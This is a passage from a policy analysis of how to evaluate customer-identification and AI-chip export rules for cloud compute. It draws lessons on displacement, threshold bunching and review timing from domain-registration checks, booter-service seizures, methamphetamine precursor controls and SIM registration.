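The quotient does not count misuse that moves outside the buffer. If all 40 cases moved to hijacked home routers, misuse in the buffer would not change and the quotient would be 0, even though the rule had prevented nothing. The cohort study protects best against this mistake because it follows attackers to places nobody thought to include in the buffer.

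### When misuse also falls outside the rule

Diffusion of benefits is a fall in misuse outside the rule. Attackers may not know which providers have to check identities, and so may avoid them all. Providers outside the rule may introduce their own checks, or an identity record from one provider may lead the police to a group that was also using ten others. If misuse in the buffer had fallen from 100 to 90 cases a month, the quotient would have been 0.25, and the total reduction would have been 50 cases a month instead of 20.

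In a 2009 review of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit, Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers collected 102 evaluations containing 574 checks for displacement or diffusion. They found displacement in 26 percent of the checks and diffusion in 27 percent. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison, the displaced crime was usually smaller than the total gain. Their results contradict the common belief that offenders simply go elsewhere.

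The 26 percent is the share of checks in which researchers saw signs of movement, not the share of crime that moved, and several checks could come from the same study. Most of the evidence also concerns physical places. A burglar who moves to another town has to travel and learn new streets, while an attacker can rent a server on another continent in minutes. Displacement is therefore probably more common among users of cheap servers than in the review. Companies that need thousands of advanced chips can't move as easily, because few suppliers can serve them.

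Evaluators also have to distinguish diffusion from excessive caution by suppliers. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, cites a CNBC report that sellers of Nvidia chips have told neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, that they won't supply any neocloud that rents capacity to Chinese firms. The November rule requires a licence only above its threshold, so losing rentals below it harms lawful customers, although officials who want China to have less computing power may welcome the loss.

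### Looking for contracts just below the threshold

A reporting threshold creates a simple test for structuring. Evaluators count contracts by size and estimate how many there would have been in each size band without the rule. They can use the pattern from before the rule or a smooth curve fitted to contracts well away from the threshold. They then look for bunching, an excess of contracts just below the line. The numbers here are invented:

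| Size, as a share of the threshold | Expected contracts | If customers shrink or split contracts | If customers leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 100 percent | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| 100 to 150 percent | 60 | 30 | 30 |

In both cases, 30 contracts are missing above the line. If there are 30 more than expected just below it, customers have shrunk their contracts, or have split them and taken the rest to another provider. If there is no excess below, they have stopped renting or moved all their business elsewhere. An excess of 12 would suggest that 12 customers shrank or split their contracts and 18 left. Evaluators should also check smaller sizes, because a customer that splits a contract of 120 percent in half would have two contracts at 60 percent, which are too small for this table, and would seem to have left.

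Bunching just below a reporting threshold is easiest to see where few contracts would normally fall. Egan and Heim expect few contracts near thresholds aimed at the largest AI models, because most customers use either far less computing power or far more. Even five contracts just below such a threshold would deserve an inquiry. But the absence of a cluster would not rule out structuring, since a customer could divide a very large job into parts that are each far below the threshold.

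#### The threshold in today's chips

The number of chips needed to reach the November rule's threshold of 12,000,000 TPP varies widely by chip model. The table uses Nvidia's published peak speeds.

| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip, approximate | Chips needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 2,400 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 330 |
| B300 | 52,000 to 60,000, depending on the version | 200 to 230 |

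Evaluators should convert every contract into TPP before they look for bunching. A customer that replaces 700 H100s with 300 B300s goes from just below the threshold to well above it, despite having fewer than half as many chips. Chips also usually come in servers of eight, and customers like round numbers. Forty B200 servers have a TPP of about 11.5 million, so a few customers who happened to want 40 would create a cluster just below the threshold. Comparing the distribution of contracts with that of earlier years would reveal this.

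For this rule, the test should use each data centre's total supply to companies from the listed countries, not just individual contracts. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold applies to access at a single data centre or across linked ones, so two Chinese tenants that each rent 60 percent of the threshold could together put a data centre above it. Perhaps only a few dozen data centres supply these companies, in which case evaluators will learn more by examining each one near the threshold than by fitting a curve.

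#### Lawful restructuring and the evidence from cash deposits

Companies may also stay below a threshold on legal advice. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites assess whether the rule would count those sites together, and whether they should separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. In the data, an operator who follows this advice looks much like one who is hiding a large customer, because both end up with smaller, less connected units.

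Evaluators can check whether the separated sites still exchange data for the same job, and whether one customer controls the tenants at every site. If the sites are independent and the rule permits the arrangement, it is lawful avoidance and shouldn't be counted as misuse. It still matters to the government, because a company that rents 90 percent of the threshold at each of ten unlinked sites has nine times the threshold in total.

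US banks have had the same problem with the $10,000 threshold for cash reports. Some customers began to split their deposits across days or accounts to stay below it. Congress made this practice, called structuring, a crime in 1986, even if the money was earned legally. In 2017 the inspector general who oversees the US tax agency reviewed a sample of the agency's structuring cases. Where the source of the money was clear, the owners had earned it legally in about nine in ten cases. Many ran ordinary businesses such as restaurants and petrol stations. So although deposits just below the threshold were good evidence that people wanted to avoid a report, they were poor evidence of another crime.

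The history of cash reports also suggests that bunching may appear late. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the requirement in its early years, and few banks complied. Customers had little reason to avoid reports that banks rarely filed. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, banks filed many more reports and customers became more evasive. If no bunching appears in the first months of a compute rule, customers may have accepted the reports, or they may not yet expect anyone to enforce the rule.

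### Reactions since 19 November 2026

By 5 December 2026, the chip rule had been in force for 16 days. The evidence about its effects consisted of news reports, prices and companies' expectations, and most of it was about suppliers.

Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four South-East Asian countries. The server makers Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers there that they can't deliver existing orders, and banks have suspended loans for related projects. The four countries are presumably Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the same document introduced a licence requirement for the chips themselves. The halt may therefore be a response more to that requirement than to the limits on remote access.

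AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the same article, gives a total of $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. At the late-November rental price of $7.19 an hour, this would pay for about 200,000 B300s for a year, or 40,000 for five years. The total combines delays with cancellations, but a contract that resumes in March with a licence is neither deterrence nor displacement.

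#### Where the chips are going

Sellers and data centres are already offering other users some of the computing power meant for Chinese customers. In *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026), two people told CNBC that unusually large numbers of chips on sale, including thousands of B300s, had been intended for data centres that rent to Chinese companies. The president of GPU Mart, a marketplace for AI hardware, said the surge was a direct result of the rule. Stan's *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (2026) reports that Asian data centres are trying to rent their capacity to Americans.

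The price of renting a B300 fell 7 percent between the end of October and 24 November, from $7.72 an hour, according to an index quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This fits the view that Chinese companies are renting less outside China. But the comparison starts almost three weeks before the rule, and by 9 November Nvidia's partners already faced a 51 percent quota for non-Chinese customers, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). An evaluator who compared October with December would attribute the quota's effects to the government.

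The resold chips may still reach Chinese users. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, found asking prices of up to $3.4 million, five to six times those in the United States. Seventeen days earlier, Downing had given a black-market price of $2.8 million for a B300 rack. The two reports don't establish that prices rose, because they may describe different products and the later figure is the top of a range. If prices did rise, smuggling could have become harder, or companies unable to rent could have been trying to buy. To tell which, evaluators would need to know how many servers were sold. They would also need to find out who bought the chips that operators are now selling.

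#### What Chinese laboratories expect

According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories may move training to China and run their finished models overseas. Moving training would be displacement if the laboratories used smuggled Nvidia chips, but not if they used Chinese-made chips, because that would be lawful under the US rule and would achieve its aim of denying these companies American computing power. Running models overseas would not avoid the rule, because the threshold depends on how much computing power is supplied, whether the customer trains models or runs them.

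The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas computing. That complete loss of access has not happened. Moonshot was also short of chips before the rule. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers because demand exceeded its computing capacity.

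Z.AI had planned to release a model called GLM-5.5 in November but did not. One source attributed the delay partly to American companies' stronger safeguards against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. The source added that the chip rule could push the release into 2027. A cohort study that recorded only release dates could not separate the effects of the safeguards from those of the chip rule, so evaluators should also ask each company which inputs it lacked.

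On 23 November Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and said that a new design let it match models about three or four times its size. If restrictions lead laboratories to use computing power more efficiently, the laboratories may rent less of it without producing weaker models. The cohort's use would then fall, which is the rule's purpose, but the figures would overstate how much the United States had gained.

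#### Why a few weeks are too short

Several parts of the rule have not taken full effect. Shipments already on their way may arrive until 21 December, and data centres with existing Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Some companies may be using capacity they reserved in the rush before the rule. A Chinese laboratory that is still training in Malaysia in December may have evaded the rule, or it may be within the transition period.

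A few weeks of data also can't distinguish a delay from a permanent change. If the time between Moonshot's releases does double, it will take about a year to observe, and one long interval could have other causes. Companies that leave their data centres may need months to find another site or buy chips, so displacement would probably appear later than the first fall in rentals, and an early evaluation would tend to overstate the rule's success.

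Evaluators can still use this period to assemble the cohort. They should list the Chinese companies that rented advanced chips abroad in 2025 and 2026, with the sites, chip models and contract dates, while operators still have those customers and can confirm the details. After February, an operator without a licence will have good reason to say as little as possible about former customers.

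## What similar rules did in other markets

No compute rule has run long enough to show where misusers go, but similar measures in older markets have. China's .cn domain registry required buyers to prove their identity, US states did the same for cold medicine, and many countries do so for mobile SIM cards. Police have also closed websites that sell cyberattacks. In the cases with good data, activity fell quickly where the measure applied, but total activity either stayed the same or recovered, usually within weeks and at most within about eighteen months.

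### Identity checks for Chinese domain names

Spam emails usually link to a website, so spammers need domain names. Mail filters block a name soon after it appears, so spammers buy names in bulk and discard them. For much of 2007 and 2008, a name ending in .cn cost one yuan, or 10 to 15 US cents, and buyers needed very little documentation.

The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which runs the .cn internet domain, announced stricter registration rules on 11 December 2009 and enforced them from 14 December. Buyers had to submit paper documents for checking. CNNIC also restricted registrations by individuals and sales through foreign registrars (registrars are firms that sell domain names to the public). The lowest price rose to 69 yuan, about $10.

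Liu, Levchenko and colleagues (2011), in *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, tracked the domain names that appeared in three collections of spam and on a widely used blacklist between November 2009 and March 2010, and looked up when spammers had registered a random sample of 1,000 of them. New .cn registrations by spammers stopped almost at once. Spammers, who had rarely used Russia's .ru ending before, registered a burst of .ru names in mid-December, and from mid-January they were registering as many .ru names as they once had .cn names. Liu and colleagues found no reduction in the total volume of spam.

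Spammers kept using .cn names for six weeks after the rule started, apparently because they had a stockpile, and then switched to .ru within a week in late January. An evaluator looking only at names in use would have concluded in early January that the rule had failed, while one looking only at .cn would have concluded in February that it had succeeded, even though the spam had only moved. If a compute rule left existing accounts unchecked, early results would mislead in the same way, because attackers could keep using accounts they had opened earlier.

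Much of the fall in .cn registrations came before CNNIC announced the rule, and Liu and colleagues suspect that some spammers had inside knowledge. This is an anticipation effect, like the rush for chips in November 2026, except that activity fell instead of rising. If the days just before the announcement are used as the baseline, the rule seems to have had very little effect.

The study can't separate the effect of the identity checks from that of the price rise. Liu and colleagues emphasise price, because spammers moved to the next cheapest domain ending. If they are right, the .cn rule was a stronger measure than an identity check alone, and it still didn't reduce the total. The study also has no comparison group and counts domain names instead of victims, so it could have missed a modest fall in harm. But the timing of the switch to .ru is hard to explain except as a response to the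 .cn changes.

#### Suspending names after complaints

Liu and colleagues also studied a measure applied after registration. In September 2010 the large American registrar eNom agreed to work with LegitScript, a firm that checks online pharmacies, to find customers who were selling medicines illegally. The researchers had identified 14,286 .com names used in spam to advertise pharmacies. eNom suspended 825 of the 1,223 registered through it, or 67 percent, by late January 2011.

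Owners transferred only 151 of the eNom names to other registrars. One sales network moved 100 of these within three days in October, probably to save them from suspension. Liu and colleagues think owners transferred the names they had invested in, for example by raising their position in search results, and abandoned the rest because new names were cheap enough that a transfer wasn't worth the trouble.

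The suspensions therefore caused real losses, but eNom had only 9 percent of the pharmacy domain names. Some of its names would have disappeared anyway, since 47 percent of those at other registrars also went offline before they expired. At eNom, 72 percent were suspended or otherwise removed. If the two groups were otherwise alike, which nobody has checked, the agreement accounts for the difference of about 25 percentage points.

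This kind of measure can disrupt misuse only if it takes effect before the attacker moves on. Spammers behind one large network of hacked computers used each domain name for less than six days on average, so a suspension in the second week would have come too late to affect them. Similarly, if an attacker rents a server for a few days and the provider reports them after they have left, the report may help investigators identify them, but it doesn't interrupt the attack.

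### Police action against services that sell attacks

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Services known as booters sell these attacks online, typically for $10 to $20 a month, often to young people who want to knock an opponent out of a video game. In many of the attacks, called "reflected" attacks, the attacker sends a small request to a badly configured machine and forges the victim's address as the sender, so the machine sends its much larger reply to the victim. Researchers count reflected attacks by running decoy machines that look badly configured.

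*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used weekly counts from such decoys between June 2016 and April 2019. Its interrupted time series model allows for the upward trend, the time of year and the date of Easter, because attacks rise in school holidays. The paper found five periods when attacks worldwide fell well below the model's predictions.

| Event at the start of the period | Change in attacks | Duration |
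|---|---|---|
| The forum HackForums closes its section for attack services, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| A British court sentences a man over the service vDOS, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, the largest service, and arrest its alleged administrators, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| A US court sentences one of the authors of the Mirai attack software, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
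| The FBI seizes 15 domain names and announces three arrests, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

The researchers looked for falls in attacks first and matched them to known events, so the table leaves out events that no fall followed. For example, a British court sentenced the operator of another service in April 2017, with no clear effect. Collier and colleagues therefore conclude that court cases have no consistent effect. They also note that other events may have contributed to the large fall in October 2018. The effect of arresting customers is unknown because attacks were already low after HackForums closed its section when police in several countries arrested 34 people in December 2016.

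Differences between countries make it more plausible that the police caused some of the falls in attacks. After the seizure of Webstresser, attacks fell in the United States, France, Germany and Poland, but not clearly in Russia, where operators have less reason to fear extradition. Attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146 percent, probably in revenge against the Dutch police who led the operation. An evaluator who looked only at Dutch victims would have concluded that the seizure increased attacks overall.

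#### Warnings

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that appeared when people in the UK searched for attack services. The adverts warned that such attacks are illegal. UK attacks had been growing throughout 2017, though more slowly than American ones. During the campaign, the slope of the UK trend fell from 3.2 to −0.1 on Collier and colleagues' index, while the American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. UK attacks began growing again within a few months of the campaign's end.

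The vDOS sentencing took place in Britain just before the adverts began, but it probably explains only the first few weeks of results, since its effect on UK attacks lasted about three weeks. The comparison also assumes that people mostly attack victims in their own country, which is plausible for quarrels between players. Collier and colleagues believe the adverts kept new customers from starting rather than persuading existing ones to stop. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds. Later campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed, short-lived results, so the British success may not be typical.

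Compute providers could try something similar at almost no cost by telling new customers on the sign-up page what they record and who can obtain it. This might deter people who don't realise that they are breaking the law or that anyone could identify them, but it would do little to deter experienced criminals, who know both.

#### Where the customers went

The December 2018 operation closed two of the three largest services. The third ended up with about 60 percent of the market, and one of the closed services returned in March under a similar name. The attack totals that services publish on their own websites then grew again, while the decoys recorded no growth. Collier and colleagues think that services had switched to attacks sent directly from hacked machines. The decoys can't detect these attacks, so they would have missed this displacement from one method to another.

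*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined the same operation with different data, five months of traffic at a major internet exchange and two internet providers. It similarly found only a temporary reduction, and one service was soon back under a new domain name.

Limited capacity also constrained displacement. When a service closed, its customers sometimes overwhelmed the smaller services they moved to, which then stopped working properly. Attackers looking for a new host would rarely face this problem because large hosting companies have plenty of spare servers, but customers looking for thousands of AI chips might.

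#### Two larger operations

Police repeated the approach on a larger scale in December 2022, when the FBI seized 49 domain names belonging to 48 services, about half of those operating. In May 2023 it seized another 13 names belonging to 11 services, nine of which it had also targeted in December. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) measured the results using two networks of decoys, attack records from the security firm Netscout and the totals that services published. They also hosted the page to which police redirected visitors from the seized sites, so they could see how many people still tried to use those sites.

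| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Services seized | 48 | 11 |
| Services that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Effect on attacks | 20 to 40 percent lower for up to six weeks | No clear effect |

The size of the first effect depends on the data. After allowing for trend and season, Vu and colleagues estimate that attacks fell by 39 and 43 percent in the two decoy networks, but by only 16 percent in Netscout's records of similar kinds of attack and 13 percent in the services' own totals. Part of the fall may still have been seasonal, because two of the four sources also show a significant drop at Christmas 2021, when police had seized nothing. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimates as an upper limit. By February attacks had recovered, and *Taking Down Booters*, Light Blue Touchpaper's summary of the study, reports that in some data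 they exceeded their earlier level.

Small new services, not the seized ones, supplied most of the growth in this recovery. The seized services that returned attracted 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than before, even though most had kept nearly the same name. Two large services that accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks survived both operations, so police had seized half of the services but less than half of the market. One of the services they did not seize had its hosting and domain names outside the United States.

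Operators also learnt from the first seizure. The share of seized domain names registered in the United States fell from 88 percent in December to 69 percent in May, although the second figure covers only 13 names. The median time between registering a new name and bringing the site back online fell from eight hours to two.

Some customers were less adaptable. About three-quarters of the internet addresses that reached the seized sites had tried only one of them, which suggests many people knew of no alternative. After PayPal closed the accounts of attack services, only 11 percent of vDOS customers who had paid that way switched to Bitcoin, according to a study that Collier and colleagues cite. The others may have given up or bought from someone else, but the small share shows how much an extra step can discourage casual buyers.

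Attack services resemble cheap cloud servers in price, speed and ease of sign-up. However, police shut down the sellers of attacks, whereas an identification rule would let sellers keep operating and check their buyers. The buyers of attacks were also unusually careless, with only about 2 percent of visits to the seized sites coming through known proxies, which hide a user's address. A rule that discouraged these typical buyers might barely affect state-backed groups and professional criminals, who already take such precautions.

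### Controls on methamphetamine ingredients

Most illegal methamphetamine in the United States once depended on the ingredients ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which only large industrial plants can make. In mid-1995 the federal government disrupted their supply. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) traced the effects using drug prices, hospital and treatment records, and arrests.

The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90 to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50 percent, treatment admissions by 35 percent, and methamphetamine use among arrestees by 55 percent. Dobkin and Nicosia found no substantial reduction in property or violent crime. The price returned to its old level within four months, while purity, admissions and drug arrests took up to eighteen months to approach theirs.

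This is the largest fall in total activity among the cases here, and the only one in which a measure of harm to people fell by half. It also shows why evaluators need several measures. An evaluator who looked only at price would have concluded more than a year too early that the recovery was complete, and one who looked only at crime would have concluded that the operation achieved nothing.

The security blog post *It's hard to change a market* quotes Dobkin and Nicosia, who attribute the success to a "highly concentrated input supply market". They expected the result to be hard to repeat for cocaine or heroin, whose supply is less centralised.

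#### How producers used each exemption

Producers found new sources partly because each federal law left some products unregulated. A 1988 law regulated the ingredients as bulk powder but not in finished products such as tablets. A 1993 law covered ephedrine tablets. A 1996 law tightened the rules for larger sales of products containing the ingredients, but exempted blister packs, the sealed sheets in which shops sell cold medicine. A 2000 law lowered the threshold for those sales from 24 to 9 grams and kept the exemption. After each change, producers switched to products that were still unregulated, and many American laboratories began extracting the ingredients from ordinary cold medicines.

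Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted this source too. Most limited how much each customer could buy, made shops keep the products out of customers' reach and required identification, and 24 made shops log purchasers. These rules are the closest parallel to customer identification for cloud services, because shops had to check many lawful customers to stop a few who intended to misuse a legal product.

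*Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) compared states that adopted these laws at different times. Police discovered 36 percent fewer laboratories, with no sign of a recovery in the first year. Most of the closed laboratories were small, so domestic production fell by only about 25 percent. But the price didn't rise, purity didn't fall, and neither drug tests nor arrests showed any reduction in use.

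Mexican producers most likely filled the gap. Between 2004 and 2006, seizures at the south-western border rose by 19 percent and the number of laboratories found in Mexico by 35 percent. Even without that response, the laws could have had only a small effect, because imports already supplied about 53 percent of the market in 2004. A 25 percent cut in the remaining 47 percent would have removed at most 12 percent of the total.

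The drug tests could have missed a reduction of that size. A workplace test detects any use in the previous three to five days, so users who halve their dose usually still test positive. The stable price is better evidence that supply did not shrink much. Dobkin and colleagues still count the closures as a policy success because fires and toxic waste from home laboratories harm the people who live nearby.

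Voluntary restrictions could also have affected the study's results. Several national chains, including Walmart and Target, planned to apply the restrictions in all their shops from around August 2005, before many states required it. Customers in states without a law might then have faced the same checks, which would make the laws seem less effective than they were. The results were much the same when the researchers looked only at the 22 states that had acted earlier. A large cloud company could create the same problem by introducing identity checks worldwide because one country required them.

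Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker used a synthetic control to study a stricter version of the laws, which made these medicines available only by prescription. They concluded that such rules can reduce the number of small laboratories, but they found no effect on prices and thought that production may shift out of state.

Mexico tightened its own controls on the ingredients in the same decade, which seems to have had more effect, at least for a while. The Department of Justice's *Drug Availability in the United States* reports that American methamphetamine prices peaked in 2007, then fell significantly in 2008 and 2009 as purity rose again. Producers in Mexico had meanwhile turned to other chemicals and methods. The timing suggests that wider coverage made displacement harder without ending it, although no study described here isolates the effect of Mexico's rules.

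### Compulsory registration of SIM cards

About 150 countries require people to show identification when they buy a prepaid SIM card, usually to make anonymous threats, fraud and terrorism harder. The evidence on whether registration reduces crime is weak, although this should be the most informative case because it involves cheap accounts, millions of lawful customers and a check at sign-up. No published study seems to have isolated the effect of registration as well as the studies of spam, attack services and cold medicine did for their rules.

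Mexico's experience is the best-known argument against such rules. It began registering mobile users in 2009 and repealed the requirement in 2012. Its legislators noted that recorded extortion calls rose by 40 percent and kidnappings by 8 percent between 2009 and 2010. But drug-related violence was rising nationwide at the time, and nobody measured what would have happened without the register. The figures rule out a dramatic success, but the register may still have helped modestly.

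The GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, concluded in 2016 that there was no empirical evidence that compulsory SIM registration directly reduces crime. The association has an interest in that conclusion because operators pay for registration. The lack of good studies also does not show that the rules fail.

False registration is better documented, though mostly through individual tests and official clean-ups. A 2022 law made SIM registration compulsory in the Philippines, largely to stop fraudulent text messages. In September 2023, its National Bureau of Investigation told senators that staff had registered a SIM with a picture of a monkey. The test shows that the system accepted a photograph without checking it, but not how common false registration is.

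Pakistan required users to confirm their SIMs with fingerprints in 2015, several years after introducing ordinary registration. Operators disconnected tens of millions of SIMs that nobody confirmed. Many of these were probably spare or abandoned, so the total does not measure criminal use, but it suggests that the earlier register did not reliably show who was using each SIM.

People who want to avoid SIM registration can buy a SIM that someone else has registered, use a foreign one, or call through an internet application. The first option is the most relevant to cloud services, where people could buy verified accounts in the same way. Since countries introduced registration in different years, researchers could use the staggered method to study its effects. They would need comparable records of phone fraud or extortion from before and after each rule, which few countries keep.

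### Conditions that favour lasting deterrence

The table compares the cases on three conditions. Coverage means how much of the market the measure reached.

| Measure | Substitutes | Cost of moving | Coverage | Effect on total activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .cn identity checks and price rise | Many other domain endings | Almost none for a new name | One national ending | None found |
| eNom suspensions | Many other registrars | Low, except for established names | 9 percent of the pharmacy names | Probably small |
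| Seizures of attack services, 2018 | One large survivor and many small services | Low, but some customers knew no alternative | Two of the three largest | About a third lower for 10 weeks |
| Seizures of attack services, 2022 | Two large survivors and new services | Low, but some customers knew no alternative | Half of the services, less than half of the attacks | 20 to 40 percent lower for up to six weeks |
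| Disruption of ingredient supply, 1995 | Few at first | High until producers found new sources | A large part of national supply | Many measures down by a third or more, recovering within 18 months |
| Identity checks for cold medicine | Mexican production | Low for drug users | Less than half of the supply | None found |
| SIM registration | Borrowed, foreign and internet numbers | Low | Whole countries | Unknown |

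The effect was strongest in 1995, when substitutes were scarce, moving was difficult and coverage was wide. Because all three conditions held at once, the comparison can't show which mattered most. The cases also differ in the people involved and in how hard the authorities tried, and researchers may have chosen to study the more striking interventions. The table therefore gives reason to expect certain results, but it can't reliably predict them.

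Scarcity did not last even in the best case. Customers were willing to pay three times the old price, so producers had a strong reason to find another source. By contrast, the British adverts deterred people who were only thinking of buying an attack, and the effect lasted as long as the adverts did. How committed buyers and sellers are may therefore matter as much as the market's structure, because a measure can discourage newcomers for as long as it continues while determined ones work around it.

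#### Ordinary cloud servers

None of the three conditions holds for attackers who need a few cheap servers, because they can switch to foreign hosts or hacked machines within minutes. The .cn case is therefore the best guide, followed by the state laws on cold medicine. Both suggest that recorded misuse at covered providers would fall sharply but total attacks would change little. Recorded misuse might start to fall before the rule took effect, and attackers might keep using old accounts for some weeks afterwards.

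Casual users may be an exception. Customers of the attack services who knew only one website, or who didn't switch from PayPal to Bitcoin, were easy to discourage. If some people who misuse cloud servers are equally casual, identity checks could stop them even though other hosts are available. The checks should then affect first-time offenders much more than established groups, which an evaluator could test by measuring the two groups separately.

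Coverage would have to be very wide to help. Russia's .ru ending replaced .cn within about a month, so an agreement among a few large countries might only shift attackers to another country. Such an agreement could still hinder them if the remaining hosts were expensive, unreliable or easy for victims to block.

#### Large AI clusters

Companies that need hundreds or thousands of advanced chips are more like the drug producers in 1995. A few firms design and make almost all of these chips, few data centres have enough to spare, and moving can take months. The November 2026 chip rule also applies abroad, so it covers much more than a rule for American providers would.

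This makes a fall in Chinese companies' total use of such chips more plausible than a fall in cyberattacks after an identification rule. But the history of cold medicine suggests that customers will move to whatever the rule doesn't cover, such as unlinked data centres and sites in the United States. The exemption for recommender systems could become another gap if customers can describe a training cluster as part of an online shop.

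Chips already in China, legally or not, will work for years, so they may also delay the effect for far longer than the spammers' six weeks.

In the longer term, the main substitute is Chinese-made chips. Switching to them is harder than finding a new source of pseudoephedrine, because it requires factories, equipment and software that take years to develop. The drug market's eighteen-month recovery therefore doesn't indicate how long the switch would take. But these customers are wealthy, have their government's support and will probably need computing power for decades, so they have even more reason than the drug producers did to pay for a replacement. If Chinese factories eventually supply enough chips, the American rule may delay these companies by several years and then no longer restrict them.

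## Setting the review timetable

The effects of comparable measures often faded within weeks or months, so a review's conclusion can depend on when it is done. An early review has too little data to distinguish a real change from chance, while a late one may have plenty of data about a rule that new technology has already made outdated.

Chip rules can change before a normal review takes place. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, announced its rescission that May and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The bureau never enforced the rule, so a review planned for the fifth year would have had nothing to examine.

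A threshold can also become outdated even if its text stays the same. Suppose, as an invented example, that the computing power needed to train a model with a certain dangerous capability halves every year. If that training just reaches the threshold when the rule takes effect, it will need only about 3 percent of the threshold five years later.

### How much data a review needs

In an invented example, there are 25 incidents a month before a rule and 20 a month afterwards, a fall of 20 percent. Three months on each side give 75 incidents against 60. If incidents are independent, the gap can be compared with its usual chance variation as follows:

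*z* = (before − after) / √(before + after) = (75 − 60) / √135 ≈ 1.3

Chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in five. Twelve months on each side give counts of 300 and 240, so *z* = 60 / √540 ≈ 2.6. Chance would produce a gap at least that large only about one time in a hundred. Researchers usually require a *z* of at least 1.96, which corresponds to one time in twenty.

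Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a real effect. The power to detect a true fall of 20 percent is only about 25 percent with three months on each side and 73 percent with twelve. The table shows how many months are needed on each side for a power of 80 percent.

| Incidents a month before the rule | To detect a 20 percent fall | To detect a 10 percent fall |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14 months | 60 months |
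| 100 | 4 months | 15 months |

Halving the effect to be detected roughly quadruples the time needed to detect it. The example target suggested earlier, a 10 percent fall in total misuse, would therefore take five years to test with 25 incidents a month. A government in that position should measure something that happens more often, such as attacks on decoy servers, or admit in advance that it can detect only larger effects.

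Detecting a change takes even longer when incidents are clustered. One attacker may rent a few servers and break into several companies in the same week. If every attacker causes four incidents, the 300 and 240 incidents come from only 75 and 60 attackers, and *z* drops back to 1.3. Evaluators would need four years of data on each side to reach 2.6 again.

If incidents are independent, the variance of the monthly counts in the baseline will be about equal to their average. If the variance is four times the average, the evaluation needs to run roughly four times as long as it would if incidents were independent. Counting attackers instead of incidents makes the calculation more accurate, but it would miss the effect of a rule that leads each attacker to hit fewer victims.

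### A schedule in five stages

In the schedule below, month 0 is the date on which providers have to comply, after any transition period.

| Stage | Timing | Task | Reason for the timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | At least the 12 months before, preferably 24 | Measure misuse and customer behaviour | Each season appears at least once |
| Compliance check | Month 3 | Test purchases and data audits | Providers can correct faults before these distort most of the first year |
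| First estimate | Month 12 | Estimate the change in total misuse | A full year allows for seasons and can reveal a large effect |
| Displacement review | Month 24 | Follow known groups and search for missing ones | Slow moves have had time to appear |
| Decision | Month 30 | Keep, change or end the rule | Most break-ins from the first two years should have come to light |

A second baseline year is worth having even if the first estimate uses only one year of data from after the rule. In the example with 25 incidents a month, it raises *z* from 2.6 to about 3 because it gives a more precise estimate of the normal level.

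The compliance check can come early because it doesn't depend on how many attacks occur. Sixty test purchases are as informative in month 3 as in month 30. Officials should not publish an estimate of the change in attacks at the same time, since three months of data would show very little.

The first estimate is provisional because victims discover break-ins late. If evaluators count only break-ins discovered within six months of happening, as suggested earlier, in month 12 they have complete figures only for the first six months. Decoy servers record attacks immediately, so the first estimate should rely mainly on them. Evaluators can add the remaining break-ins in month 18.

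Displacement takes longer to measure. A group counts as stopped only after six months without activity, and investigators then need several more months to look for it under other names. The methamphetamine market took up to eighteen months to recover from the loss of its ingredients, so a review after one year could have mistaken a temporary shortage for a lasting one.

By month 30, the six-month limit has passed for every break-in in the first two years. The government can then apply the criteria it published at the start. If it extends the rule because the evidence is inconclusive, it should set the date of the second decision at the same time.

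### Events that should bring a review forward

Some changes can't wait for the next date. A government could commit itself to start a review within, say, 60 days of any of these events:

- Independent tests show that developers can produce a dangerous capability with a tenth of the computing power that the threshold assumes.
- A new chip cuts the number of chips needed to reach the threshold by half.
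- An attacker uses rented computing power to cause severe harm.
- Providers outside the rule gain a large share of the market.
- A court or a new law changes which customers or providers the rule covers.
- A large share of providers fail the compliance check, or a database of customer identities leaks.

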